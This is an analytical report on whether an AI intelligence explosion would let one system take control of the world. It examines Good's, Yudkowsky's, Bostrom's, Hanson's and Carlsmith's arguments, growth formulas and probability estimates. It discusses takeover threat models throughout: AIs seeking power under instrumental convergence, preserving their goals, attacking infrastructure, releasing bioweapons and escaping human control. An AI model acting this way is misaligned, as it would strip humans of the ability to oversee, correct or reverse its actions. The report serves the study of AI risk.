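# Whether an AI that undergoes an intelligence explosion could take control of the world

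## What are an intelligence explosion and a decisive strategic advantage?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which do the same faster, until they far exceed human ability. It is central to the debate about catastrophic risk from AI because the resulting system might be powerful enough to take control of human affairs, and people might be unable to take it back. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it looks less remote now that AI companies use their own models for part of the research behind the next ones. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that some companies report that this already speeds up the work.

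Some writers treat control of the world as a consequence of an intelligence explosion, while others think that claim needs separate evidence. To judge between these views, readers need to know what "intelligence explosion" and "decisive strategic advantage" mean and how much each term already assumes.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

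This single inference follows from the definition, because a machine that is better than people at everything intellectual is also better at designing machines. It requires no account of how the machine works or what it is for. If a system outdid every lawyer and doctor but was poor at AI research, it would not meet the definition, and we could infer nothing about its successors. Outdoing people only at AI research would not meet the definition either, but it might still start the process.

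Good's premises establish only one step, from the first such machine to a better second one. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that an explosion depends on repeating that step, with each machine building the next. The definition doesn't specify how much better each machine will be or how long it will take to build. If each gain were half the previous one, the improvements would never stop, but their total would never exceed twice the first gain.

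The argument also leaves open whether people could control the machine, as Good recognized. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Quotations often omit this condition, but Gizmodo reprints the full sentence.

Recursive self-improvement, the current name for this repeated process, means using an AI system's own abilities to improve that system or build its successor, over many cycles. One form is a program rewriting its own code. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a looser arrangement of AI agents, human staff, automated tests and computers, in which each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for the next. Ord uses the term even when humans still do almost all the work or the gains soon run out, so recursive self-improvement in this broad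 sense need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

### Returns on reinvested thought

Whether an AI's self-improvement leads to an intelligence explosion depends on the rate of return. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes this as how much extra cognitive work a system gains by using cognitive work to improve its own cognition, through better algorithms or more and faster computers.

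He illustrated it with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started up at the University of Chicago on 2 December 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to is called k. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. For AI, k is the amount of cognitive work gained from each unit of cognitive work reinvested.

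How fast a feedback loop grows can depend as much on how long each cycle takes as on the return from each cycle. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, compared with around 2.3 in a bomb. The pile's neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down 28 minutes later, growing by a factor of roughly 16,000. Growth was this slow because about 0.6% of the neutrons from a splitting atom come late, from the breakdown of its fragments, and the pile needed these to get k above 1. If the immediate ("prompt") neutrons alone had given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

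Yudkowsky used the nuclear pile to distinguish three cases, and gave the argument that supporters of each might make. He did not offer it as evidence about AI. A pile is not intelligent and does not push a control rod back out, whereas a capable agent might look for a way around an obstacle.

If k is below 1, the process dies out. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computing for each equal step in performance, so an amount of work w might yield an improvement of only log(w). Putting that improvement back into the work then hardly helps. If w is 1,000 units and the logarithm is natural, the first round yields 6.908. Adding that to the original work raises the yield to 6.915, and a third round doesn't change the first three decimals. In that case, engineers might build millions of machines as able as the mathematician John von Neumann and find that together they achieved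 only logarithmically more than one.

If k is slightly above 1, the result is steady acceleration, which Yudkowsky called "intelligence combustion". He attributed this view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson. The world economy is already full of clever agents who reinvest their discoveries, and it has grown roughly exponentially for many decades without collapsing or exploding. On this view, AIs would join that economy as a new kind of worker. Growth would be much faster than it is today, and Hanson predicted that the economy would take between a month and a year to double. But no single machine would contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress.

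An intelligence explosion occurs if k is far above 1 and the returns come quickly. The people who invented farming, science and computers could not use them to give themselves larger brains or faster neurons. An AI could make the equivalent improvements to itself, and some of these, such as rewriting its software or getting more servers, would not have to wait for anyone to build a chip factory. Yudkowsky also appealed to human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* took to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which is at least some sign that further intelligence does not get exponentially harder to achieve at each step. He admitted that this was a drastic simplification.

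Researchers have since tried to turn the metaphor into something one could measure. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a "recursive reproduction number":

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly a gain in AI research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that effect that survives evaluation, training and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a small advance would make later research 10% more productive, but only half of that effect survives, and the advance also makes the next one 4% harder to find. R is then (10% × 0.5) / 4% = 1.25, and gains build on one another from cycle to cycle. If the next advance were 6% harder to find, R would be about 0.83 and the effect would fade.

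Burtsev's formula does not include the overall pace of research. A company that doubles its budget may therefore make fast progress with R well below 1, while a loop with R just above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. Steeply rising test scores are thus weak evidence of whether R is above 1. The threshold of R = 1 also does not correspond to any particular level of intelligence. R can fall back below 1 once the accessible discoveries run short, and the explosion would then stop partway.

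A common kind of model assumes that the rate of improvement is proportional to current capability raised to some power r. Growth is slower than exponential if r is below 1 and exponential if r equals 1. If r is above 1, capability becomes infinite in a finite time. Ord doubts that anyone in the field takes this infinity literally, and he shows that growth can be faster than any exponential without it. Capability could become infinite in finite time only if the time needed to produce each new generation shrank towards zero. Training and testing a successor takes some time, so Ord expects such a burst of progress to end when that time can shrink no further. The question of control does not depend on infinite growth, because a process that multiplied ability a thousandfold and then levelled off would also leave human researchers behind.

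### From superintelligence to a singleton

Most of the remaining terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that thinks far better than humans do in "virtually all domains of interest", so a chess program that beats every human player does not qualify. He distinguishes three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but far faster. At ten thousand times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of a large number of lesser minds whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly cleverer, roughly as humans are cleverer than chimpanzees. Bostrom argues that any one of these could eventually build the others.

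Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence. Bostrom calls it slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A slow takeoff would leave people time to draft treaties and train experts, while in a fast one they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand. Takeoff may include what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point after which the system's own efforts drive most of its further improvement. He expects growth to be fastest just after that point.

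A takeoff may happen inside one project or across many at once. Which happens depends on the lead, meaning the gap in time or capability between the most advanced project and the next. A large enough lead could give its holder a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as technological and other advantages great enough for "complete world domination". A country that could win any war it chose to fight, but only with ruinous losses and with its rivals still standing, would not meet this definition. Neither would an AI that wrecked civilisation and was destroyed in the process, because it would not control the world afterwards.

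A project that used such an advantage to suppress its competitors could form a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and exert effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a superintelligent machine would all count. A singleton is therefore not the same as an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the world's future against the will of humans, who can no longer reverse it.

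An actor can also have a decisive advantage without using it. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and Bostrom thinks it may have had, or been in a position to get, a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and von Neumann were among those who favoured threatening or launching a first strike to keep the monopoly. The US government instead offered in 1946 to place nuclear technology under an international agency, but Stalin refused, and no singleton formed. Bostrom lists what holds human groups back in such a position: they dislike staking everything on a gamble, conspirators have to fear one another, and conquest kills people and is expensive. He suspects that these concerns would restrain a single unified AI less, though that is a claim about what the AI would choose to do with its power.

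### Could it, and would it?

Arguments about AI and catastrophe often conflate whether an intelligence explosion will happen, whether the resulting system could take control, and whether it would try. Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, separates power from motive in his reconstruction of Bostrom's argument. One premise is that a superintelligence would have the means to bring any resources on Earth, including humans, under its control. Another, which someone could accept or reject independently of the first, is that cognitive ability does not determine goals.

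Whether an intelligence explosion will happen is unsettled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates the returns for an explosion sustained by software alone, with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (the share of AI research tasks that AI can do) and 1.07 for efficiency (the research output from each unit of computing). Both are above 1, the level beyond which the process would sustain itself. But the 95% ranges extend below 1, from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency, so the data are also compatible with the process dying out. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few generations of self-improvement do not establish that the gains will keep compounding. AI researchers disagree about whether an explosion is possible, according to *AI Researchers'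 Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

The usual argument that such a system would try to take control rests on instrumental convergence, a thesis that Bostrom (2012) sets out in detail in *The Superintelligent Will*. An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal about the future if it survives, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent and gains resources. Agents with very different goals would therefore have reason to seek the same means, which would often include power over human affairs. Bostrom adds that the reasoning is more complicated when an agent has rivals of similar strength. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* tests the thesis using decision theory and finds some support for it. It finds biases towards choices that leave less to chance and towards preserving one's present desires, but these are much weaker than a drive to take control of the world.

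This report is about whether the system would have the means to take control. That question applies even to an AI with harmless goals, just as one can ask whether an army could seize the capital without assuming that its generals want to. Yudkowsky also set motives aside when he asked how fast an AI could improve itself.

The separation is not perfect, though. In *Superintelligence 7*, a commentary on Bostrom's book, Katja Grace (2014) observes that the copies of an AI might together outperform the whole of humanity and still have no strategic advantage, because different owners might run them for different purposes. Whether a million copies form a single contender for power therefore depends partly on what they want, since they may not be a contender at all if each works for its own customer rather than toward a shared aim.

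## Does control of the world follow from an intelligence explosion without further argument?

An intelligence explosion does not by itself put anyone in control of the world. It makes AI systems more capable, but control depends on how one system compares with everyone else and on what it can get people and machines to do. Writers disagree about how much further argument is needed to conclude that an explosion would lead to control.

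### One claim or several?

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky first separates the explosion from the question of control and then joins the two. He asks readers to study the returns on self-improvement separately from whether anyone could monitor AI projects well enough to prevent an explosion, and from whether an AI would want to improve as fast as it could. This is to avoid what he calls "round-robin" arguments, in which a sceptic defends each of two claims by switching to the other, so that neither is examined properly. For example, a sceptic might say that it doesn't matter whether an explosion is possible, because monitoring would prevent it. When asked what happens if the monitoring fails, the sceptic replies that this doesn't matter either, because an explosion is impossible.

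Yudkowsky proposes assuming only the obstacles that exist today. Under this assumption, people still protect their computers with firewalls, but no global agency hunts for self-improving AIs. He adds that nobody has a reason to hold back an intelligence explosion unless they expect one to happen if they don't.

Directly after this, though, he sums up the wider debate in four theses, and his Intelligence Explosion Thesis covers power as well as growth. It claims first that recursive self-improvement could make an AI more capable very quickly by human standards. From this he infers that relying on reacting to AIs, and on restraining or punishing them, is unlikely to succeed in the long run, and that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI "can end up mostly determining the final outcomes" for life that began on Earth. The other three theses concern the goals an AI could have,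 the complexity of human values and the means that most agents would seek, so none of the four is devoted to power over the world.

Yudkowsky hedges these claims and warns that the arguments around them are much more complex than his summary. The inference still has a gap, because an estimate of how fast an AI would improve if nobody interfered cannot show that interference would fail. That depends on how soon people would notice and what they could do, which he had just set aside. Speed is relevant, since no legislature could respond to a takeoff that lasted a weekend, though the data centre's staff might.

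Believers can also argue in a circle. When asked why one AI would get far ahead of the others, they can answer that a superintelligence would be powerful enough to suppress its rivals. When asked why it would be that powerful, they can answer that it would be far ahead of everyone else.

Writers often move from an intelligence explosion to control of the world with few steps in between. Muehlhauser and Helm, in a paper on machine ethics, report that many researchers think an intelligence explosion could produce an AI so powerful that "we would not be able to stop it". *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a chapter of an AI safety textbook, describes a system that discovers fundamental improvements to its algorithms and becomes superintelligent in every domain within weeks. Within hours, it could then attack infrastructure worldwide, release several bioweapons and gain irreversible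 control of critical resources.

Grey and Segerie argue that human decision-makers need days or weeks to understand a threat and coordinate a response. This explains why people might react too late. But they assume, without explaining how, that the system would get the laboratories, network access, and machines or helpers that such attacks require. Faster thinking also would not make a pathogen grow faster.

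Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has separate chapters on how fast an intelligence explosion might go, whether a single project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and what abilities an AI might use to take over. A reader can accept that an explosion would be fast and still reject the claim that one project would gain such an advantage.

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, divides Bostrom's argument further, into numbered propositions. Three of them carry the step from explosion to control:

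- A system with sufficient intelligence, compared with its rivals, will gain a decisive strategic advantage and decide what happens to the world (Proposition 1).
- A system that undergoes an intelligence explosion is likely to attain that advantage (Proposition 2).
- A system whose intelligence grows exponentially is undergoing an explosion that will lead to the advantage (Proposition 8, which Benthall thinks Bostrom accepts implicitly).

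Benthall set out to refute Bostrom, yet he provisionally accepts the first and last of these and aims his criticism at the explosion. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence I increases is the effort put into improving it, O, divided by "recalcitrance", R, which is how strongly the system resists improvement:

dI/dt = O / R

If effort rises in line with intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall lets recalcitrance rise in line with intelligence too. Suppose effort is 2I + 1 and recalcitrance is I + 1. The rate of improvement, which is effort divided by recalcitrance, is then 1.5 when I is 1, about 1.91 when I is 10, and about 1.99 when I is 100. It never reaches 2, so intelligence eventually grows at a nearly steady pace rather than exploding. Benthall expects recalcitrance to rise partly because a system cannot get better data just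 by rewriting itself.

This leaves the step to control untested, and it needs testing because the propositions don't establish it. Proposition 1 implies that if some amount of intelligence is sufficient for world domination, a system with that amount can achieve it. But it doesn't specify how much is sufficient or whether an explosion would supply it. Proposition 1 also concerns intelligence relative to others, while Proposition 8 concerns a single system's growth. If two AIs both double in intelligence every month and one is a month ahead, both grow exponentially, but the leader always has exactly twice its rival's intelligence. Their growth rate doesn't determine whether that lead is enough for world domination.

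*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* takes the opposite approach to Grey and Segerie. It traces a path from a hazardous AI process to real-world effects, their spread, failed attempts to intervene, a catastrophe for civilisation, failed recovery and permanent loss. It states, "Each arrow requires a separate empirical or theoretical argument." The aim is to keep readers from mistaking exceptional performance on a cognitive task for evidence of a complete route to extinction. A takeover requires fewer steps, since an AI could gain permanent control without causing a catastrophe first, but each step still needs its own argument.

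### The argument in four premises

Written out, the argument runs as follows:

1. An intelligence explosion occurs.
2. One AI system, or a group of systems acting together, gains a large lead over all others.
3. That system or group can turn its cognitive superiority into real-world power, such as control of money, weapons, infrastructure and human labour.
4. Nobody stops it before its control becomes irreversible.

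If all four premises are true, the system could take control of the world, but it would not necessarily try to. Each premise can be false even if the ones before it are true.

An explosion might not produce a large lead. Five companies might automate their research in the same month, or one company might sell access to its best model to everyone else. The world would then contain several superintelligent systems, none able to dominate the rest. Together, they could still leave people powerless. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) observes that chimpanzees have lost out to humans even though no single human or institution rules the world. The four premises therefore describe one route to AI control, and a flaw in them would not rule out the others.

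An intelligence explosion might give an AI a large lead in ability without giving it power. For example, a system far ahead of all others in mathematics and programming might only answer questions for a company's staff on a sealed network. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* lists several things besides cognitive ability that such a system might lack: the autonomy to act without supervision, resources, authority that people have delegated to it, and coordination with other systems or people. A model that runs continuously with tools and memory can pose quite different risks from the same model answering single questions. The sealed system could still do harm if the staff acted on its answers without checking them, but its influence would depend on the staff as well as on its intelligence.

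Even a powerful AI system might fail to take control. Carlsmith finds it plausible that AI systems will steal money, seize infrastructure or manipulate people on a large scale, and that humans will still contain them. He expects serious incidents to prompt recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, just as nuclear accidents led some countries to use less nuclear power. These responses are less likely to work if AI improves so fast that the first serious incident is the last chance to respond.

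The premises are not independent. A faster explosion tends to give a system a larger lead, which makes it easier for the system to gain power and harder for anyone to stop it. Someone who expects the explosion to last a few days can reasonably give all the later premises a high probability, while someone who expects it to last ten years has much less reason to.

Splitting an argument into premises can also make its conclusion look too unlikely, as Carlsmith acknowledges. People tend to avoid very high probabilities, so each added premise lowers the total. A forecaster who gives every premise 80% gets 41% from four premises and 17% from eight, even if the eight only restate the four in smaller pieces. Merging premises can have the opposite effect by hiding how many things must all be true, and Yudkowsky's thesis is open to that criticism.

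### Is the ability to take over part of the definition?

The quickest way to bypass the last three premises is to argue that a superintelligence could do almost anything, including take over the world. This argument is valid, because if a system really could do almost anything, nobody would need separate evidence about its rivals, its resources or the governments opposing it.

By Bostrom's definition, a superintelligence outthinks humans in virtually every domain, presumably including military strategy and persuasion. This doesn't establish that it could do "almost anything", because it could be better than every human at a task and still fail at it. It would be a far better strategist than any general, but it could still lose a war, just as a brilliant general with a hundred soldiers can lose to a mediocre one with a hundred thousand. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes "better than human"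 from "arbitrarily capable", and expects that real systems might fall anywhere between the two.

One could instead define a superintelligence as a system that can achieve its goals whatever stands in its way. Such a system could take over the world by definition, but it would be much harder to show that an intelligence explosion would produce one. The usual case for an explosion is that AI systems can get better at AI research, which gives some reason to expect enormous cognitive ability. That leaves open the original question of whether such ability would overcome every obstacle. The argument sounds convincing because the meaning of "superintelligence" shifts from great cognitive ability, in the step where an explosion produces one, to the power to do almost anything, in the step where it takes over.

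Defining superintelligence to include the ability to take over the world does not make a takeover possible. Yudkowsky made this point about definitions when answering critics who had defined self-improvement so narrowly that an intelligence explosion became impossible. One definition required an isolated program to increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description, which can grow only as the logarithm of time. Yudkowsky answered that "choice of definitions has no power to affect physical reality". A program that solved protein folding and built new technology would matter whether or not it met the critics' definition.

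His use of "intelligence" helps explain why growth and power come together in his thesis. He is interested in a system powerful enough that it no longer matters whether anyone calls it intelligent. If intelligence means something close to the power to change the world, an explosion of intelligence is already an explosion of power. Carlsmith instead uses "more intelligent" to mean only better at things like planning, learning, communicating and remembering, and he explicitly leaves out "achieving objectives", so whether greater intelligence brings greater power remains a factual question.

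A better argument for the same conclusion depends on the size of the gap in ability. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, considers the objection that the cleverest people in history have not always been the most powerful. She replies that the differences between individual humans could be microscopic next to the gap between humans and a superintelligence, which might also run as thousands or millions of copies. In her view, people have largely been able to impose their will on the world because humanity's collective cognitive power far exceeds that of other species.

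She also compares the situation to playing chess against Garry Kasparov. You could predict that he would win without knowing which moves he would make. This is a fair answer to anyone who refuses to believe in a takeover until they hear exactly how it would happen. It is weaker as evidence that a takeover would succeed, because chess players start with equal forces and a long record of games shows that stronger players usually win. If Kasparov gave up his queen and both rooks, a decent club player would beat him. An AI in a company's data centre would also start with few resources, because other people own the land, the factories and the weapons.

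The comparison with other species is stronger, since it concerns power over the real world, but Carlsmith calls it "far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. A single human without education or tools would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, so culture and technology may explain much of what people attribute to intelligence. People will also decide much about how they build AI systems and what they connect them to, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

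A superintelligence could be powerful despite these objections, because many copies of an AI could share knowledge and build up their own technology, much as human societies do. A very large gap in ability is a good reason to take the third premise seriously, but it doesn't make the premise true by definition. It is also little evidence about whether rivals would have equally capable systems.

### Who relies on the step?

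Advocates of winning an AI race rely on the step from an intelligence explosion to control of the world as much as people who fear an AI takeover do. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps, but notes that the boundaries are porous and that many experts hedge.

Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI to gain overwhelming power over everyone else. They think automated AI research would turn even a small lead into one that rivals could not close. The leader could then develop weapons capable of disarming its opponents with little loss, and force every other AI programme to stop. In the extinction doctrine, AI advances about as fast and becomes about as powerful, but humans lose control of it. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to do much of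 the work people do now, but not to let one actor prevail over all the others or to end civilisation.

The first two camps therefore agree that superintelligence would bring decisive power, but disagree about who would hold it. Supporters of the dominance doctrine assume that the AI's operators would keep it under control. Some of them want the United States and other democracies to stay ahead and use their lead to press rivals into an agreement that limits the spread of advanced AI. Amadori and colleagues point out that these writers generally don't predict with confidence that the democracies would win, but argue that countries must race anyway.

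Racing to build superintelligence first is much less urgent if an intelligence explosion would not give the winner control of the world. A country that came second would be poorer and less well armed than it might have been, but the winner could not control it. Countries would therefore have less reason to cut corners on safety to come first. Supporters of a race who expect a superintelligence to overpower a nuclear-armed state can hardly be consistent if they dismiss an AI takeover on the ground that software has no real power. They would have to show that the operators could control the superintelligence.

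Even some of the strongest statements of this view are hedged. Amadori and colleagues quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who says that whoever controls superintelligence will "quite possibly" have enough power to seize control from forces that lack it.

### How much does the step matter to the overall risk?

Carlsmith gives the loss of human control a probability of its own. His argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy and persuasion, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would involve. He assigned a rough probability to each of six premises, on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

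| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
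| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounds to 5%. If the disempowerment step had a probability of 95% instead of 40%, the total would be 12.2%, about 2.4 times as high. Even at 100%, the total would be 12.8%, because the other premises still have to hold.

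Carlsmith gives a 40% probability that AI systems disempower humanity, assuming that they have already sought power in ways their developers did not intend and have together done over a trillion dollars of damage. This is not the probability of a takeover after an intelligence explosion, because it covers gradual as well as explosive improvement in AI. Carlsmith also does not assume a fast takeoff, and he counts disempowerment by many AI systems as well as by one.

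The 40% figure is even compatible with near certainty that disempowerment would follow an explosion. Suppose that, given the first four premises, an explosion has a one in four chance of happening, and disempowerment is 95% likely if it does. Disempowerment would then have to be about 22% likely without an explosion, since a quarter of 95% plus three quarters of 22% is about 40%. Carlsmith does not give such a breakdown, but he writes that disempowerment is far from a foregone conclusion "especially in slower take-off scenarios", which suggests that he would consider it more likely in faster ones.

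In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He gave only that one figure, so readers cannot tell whether he had changed his mind about disempowerment or about something else. If he had changed only the disempowerment premise, he would have needed to raise it from 40% to at least 78%.

Reviewers of Carlsmith's argument gave this premise probabilities ranging from well under 1% to 95%. In 2023, a group of superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting contests, put it at 5%. Combining that figure with Carlsmith's other numbers lowers the argument's overall probability to 0.6%. The spread suggests that informed people do not find this step obvious in either direction, even when they assume that AI systems have already caused enormous harm.

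Surveys of experts mostly address other parts of the argument. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a 2023 survey of machine learning researchers in which 53% thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey described it as a feedback loop in which AI automates most research and development, making technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. This concerns the first premise, and a researcher who expects such an explosion could also expect many companies and countries to share in it.

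Other forecasts concern harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Carlsmith assumes ten times that much damage before he considers disempowerment, and an event of the size in the survey could happen without any AI gaining lasting control of anything.

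The probability of losing control is more relevant to this question, but experts disagree about it, according to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). The paper's definition of loss of control is also broader than a takeover after an intelligence explosion. It covers any case in which advanced AI systems operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it, including when people passively hand control over. To address the question directly, a survey would have to ask forecasters how likely it is that one system, or several acting together, would end up in control if an intelligence explosion happened.

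## Would one system get far enough ahead of its rivals?

Hanson and Yudkowsky began debating on a blog in 2008 whether an intelligence explosion would leave one AI system far ahead of all others, and they debated it in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expects a local explosion, in which a single project gets far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expects a global one, in which an economy of AIs speeds up together and no member gets very far ahead of the rest.

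### One project or a whole economy

Even if knowledge helps people to produce more knowledge, the country that knows the most doesn't get further and further ahead, because its ideas spread to other countries. When Yudkowsky wrote about this in 2013, China's economy was growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Chimpanzees couldn't catch up with early humans this way, because humans' genetic improvements never entered the chimpanzee gene pool. How far an AI project could get ahead depends on whether its discoveries spread to its rivals.

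Yudkowsky describes two extreme cases. In the local one, the projects have built their AIs so differently that they can hardly use one another's improvements. A project would find it easier to train its AI on a large downloaded dataset than to transplant what another AI has learned. In the global one, a few good techniques have replaced the rest, and AIs are similar enough to exchange code and even learned knowledge. Each AI then gets most of its improvements from outside, and none could undergo an intelligence explosion by itself. Today's language models fall somewhere in between. Most share a basic design, and a developer can train one model on another's answers, but nobody can directly copy what one model has learned into another of a different size.

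Leading projects might also hide their results, as hedge funds hide their trading strategies. But selling a discovery often earns more than keeping it secret. Stephen King, for example, sells each novel to hundreds of thousands of readers and buys other people's books with the proceeds, rather than keeping the novel to himself. If an AI developer can earn far more by selling an innovation than by using it alone, it will probably sell. Katja Grace similarly argues that the inventor of writing would have been unwise to keep it secret in an attempt to take power alone. She doubts that AI companies will agonise over whether to share their innovations, because one option will be obviously better in the circumstances.

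At the local extreme, there are only a few leading projects, and one of them makes a basic improvement to its algorithms that it hasn't shared. At the global extreme, there are very many projects, and those that fall behind improve faster because they can buy older knowledge cheaply. The leaders also don't destroy or absorb the laggards, and by the time anyone has solved 90% of a hard scientific problem, someone else has solved at least 88% of it.

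A local explosion also requires the leading AI to remain a single agent as it spreads across more computers. In Yudkowsky's global extreme, a large AI has to split up because its parts cannot exchange information fast enough, and the parts then pursue their own goals. The parts would then be rivals to each other, even if the project had no outside rivals.

These conditions need not occur together. For example, a world could have a dozen secretive projects with nearly identical designs. But Yudkowsky thinks that high enough returns on self-improvement would produce a singleton almost regardless of the other conditions. If a simple trick gave its discoverer superintelligence and advanced nanotechnology within five seconds, the runner-up would be very unlikely to find the same trick in that time. The discoverer would also have no reason to sell the trick, since it could gain far more by keeping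 quiet until it had finished. Yudkowsky allows one exception, which is that large minds might inevitably split.

He doesn't believe in the five-second trick, and uses it only to show what happens in the extreme case. The logic is hard to fault, but it makes the dispute depend on how large the returns are, which is still uncertain. Returns just above the self-sustaining level would give rivals plenty of time.

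Hanson doubts that any single discovery would matter so much. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he describes the local scenario as one where a small team, with tiny resources by world standards, finds a big innovation in AI architecture. He is sceptical because, as Grace quotes him, in nine years as an AI researcher he never saw the choice between reasonable architectures make a huge difference, and getting many details right mattered more. A comment on his blog, Overcoming Bias, apparently written by Hanson after he read Yudkowsky's two scenarios, repeats this objection.

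The history of AI since then partly supports each side. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, an architecture that made a huge difference, and most leading language models now use some version of it. But Google published the design, and other companies, including OpenAI, built on it, so even this large innovation didn't give Google a lasting lead.

Hanson's objection also doesn't cover every local explosion. A project that made many small improvements faster than others could copy them would get further ahead without any brilliant idea, and Yudkowsky gives high returns, more than architecture, as his main reason for expecting a local explosion. Being ahead could also help a system because, with no equals, it would face little competition for paid work. It could then support itself with a small part of its computing power and use the rest for research.

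Yudkowsky moved somewhat towards Hanson's view. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms, which helped persuade him that the global scenario was "not completely unthinkable". He added that the outcome might be close enough for policy to decide it, for instance if a well-funded project with good researchers gained enough of an advantage over the next one.

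A global explosion could still exclude humans. AIs can pass a new algorithm for thinking to one another, but people can't install it in their brains. Yudkowsky compares people to a poor country whose laws keep out foreign investment. An outside investor might find a way to help the inhabitants, but it would earn more elsewhere, so it would help only if it cared about them for their own sake. Competition among AIs therefore protects AIs from one another better than it protects people.

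### What a three-month lead is worth

Bostrom argues that the number of contenders depends on the speed of takeoff. If takeoff lasts days or weeks, the first project will probably finish before the next one starts. If it lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. At intermediate speeds, either could happen. In the historical technology races he considers, the gap between the leader and the next project ranged from a few months to a few years. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and the United States launched a satellite four months after Sputnik.

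A simple formula shows why speed matters. Suppose that capability, on some suitable scale, doubles every d months, and that the follower is L months behind on the same path. The leader's capability divided by the follower's is then

2^(L/d)

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | One-month lead | One-week lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.06 times | 1.01 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 1.3 times | 1.05 times |
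| 1 month | 8 times | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 week | about 8,000 times | about 20 times | 2 times |

The same three-month lead gives very little advantage in the top row and an enormous advantage in the bottom row. In Yudkowsky's local extreme, the leader can shut down even a rival that is only seven days behind. Capability would have to double about every 17 hours for a seven-day lead to amount to a thousandfold difference.

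A large ratio might not last, however. Suppose that an explosion consists of ten monthly doublings, about a thousandfold improvement, and then stops. The leader finishes after ten months. A follower three months behind is eight times less capable for most of that period, but reaches the same level in month 13. If each doubling instead takes a day, the leader finishes in ten days, about 80 days before the follower begins. With monthly doublings, the leader would have to win against a rival undergoing its own explosion, whereas with daily doublings it would face the rest of the world more or less as it is today.

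Growth could also be uneven before takeoff, but one project would find it hard to build a big lead in that period. Grace points out that before the crossover, most of an AI's improvement comes from the rest of the world. The rest of the world must then be improving at a similar rate.

Copying shortens the lead, L. If the follower can reproduce each advance one month after the leader makes it, a three-month lead becomes a one-month lead, and with monthly doubling the ratio between them falls from 8 to 2. But with weekly doubling, a one-month delay still leaves the leader about 20 times ahead, so copying keeps rivals close only if it speeds up as progress does.

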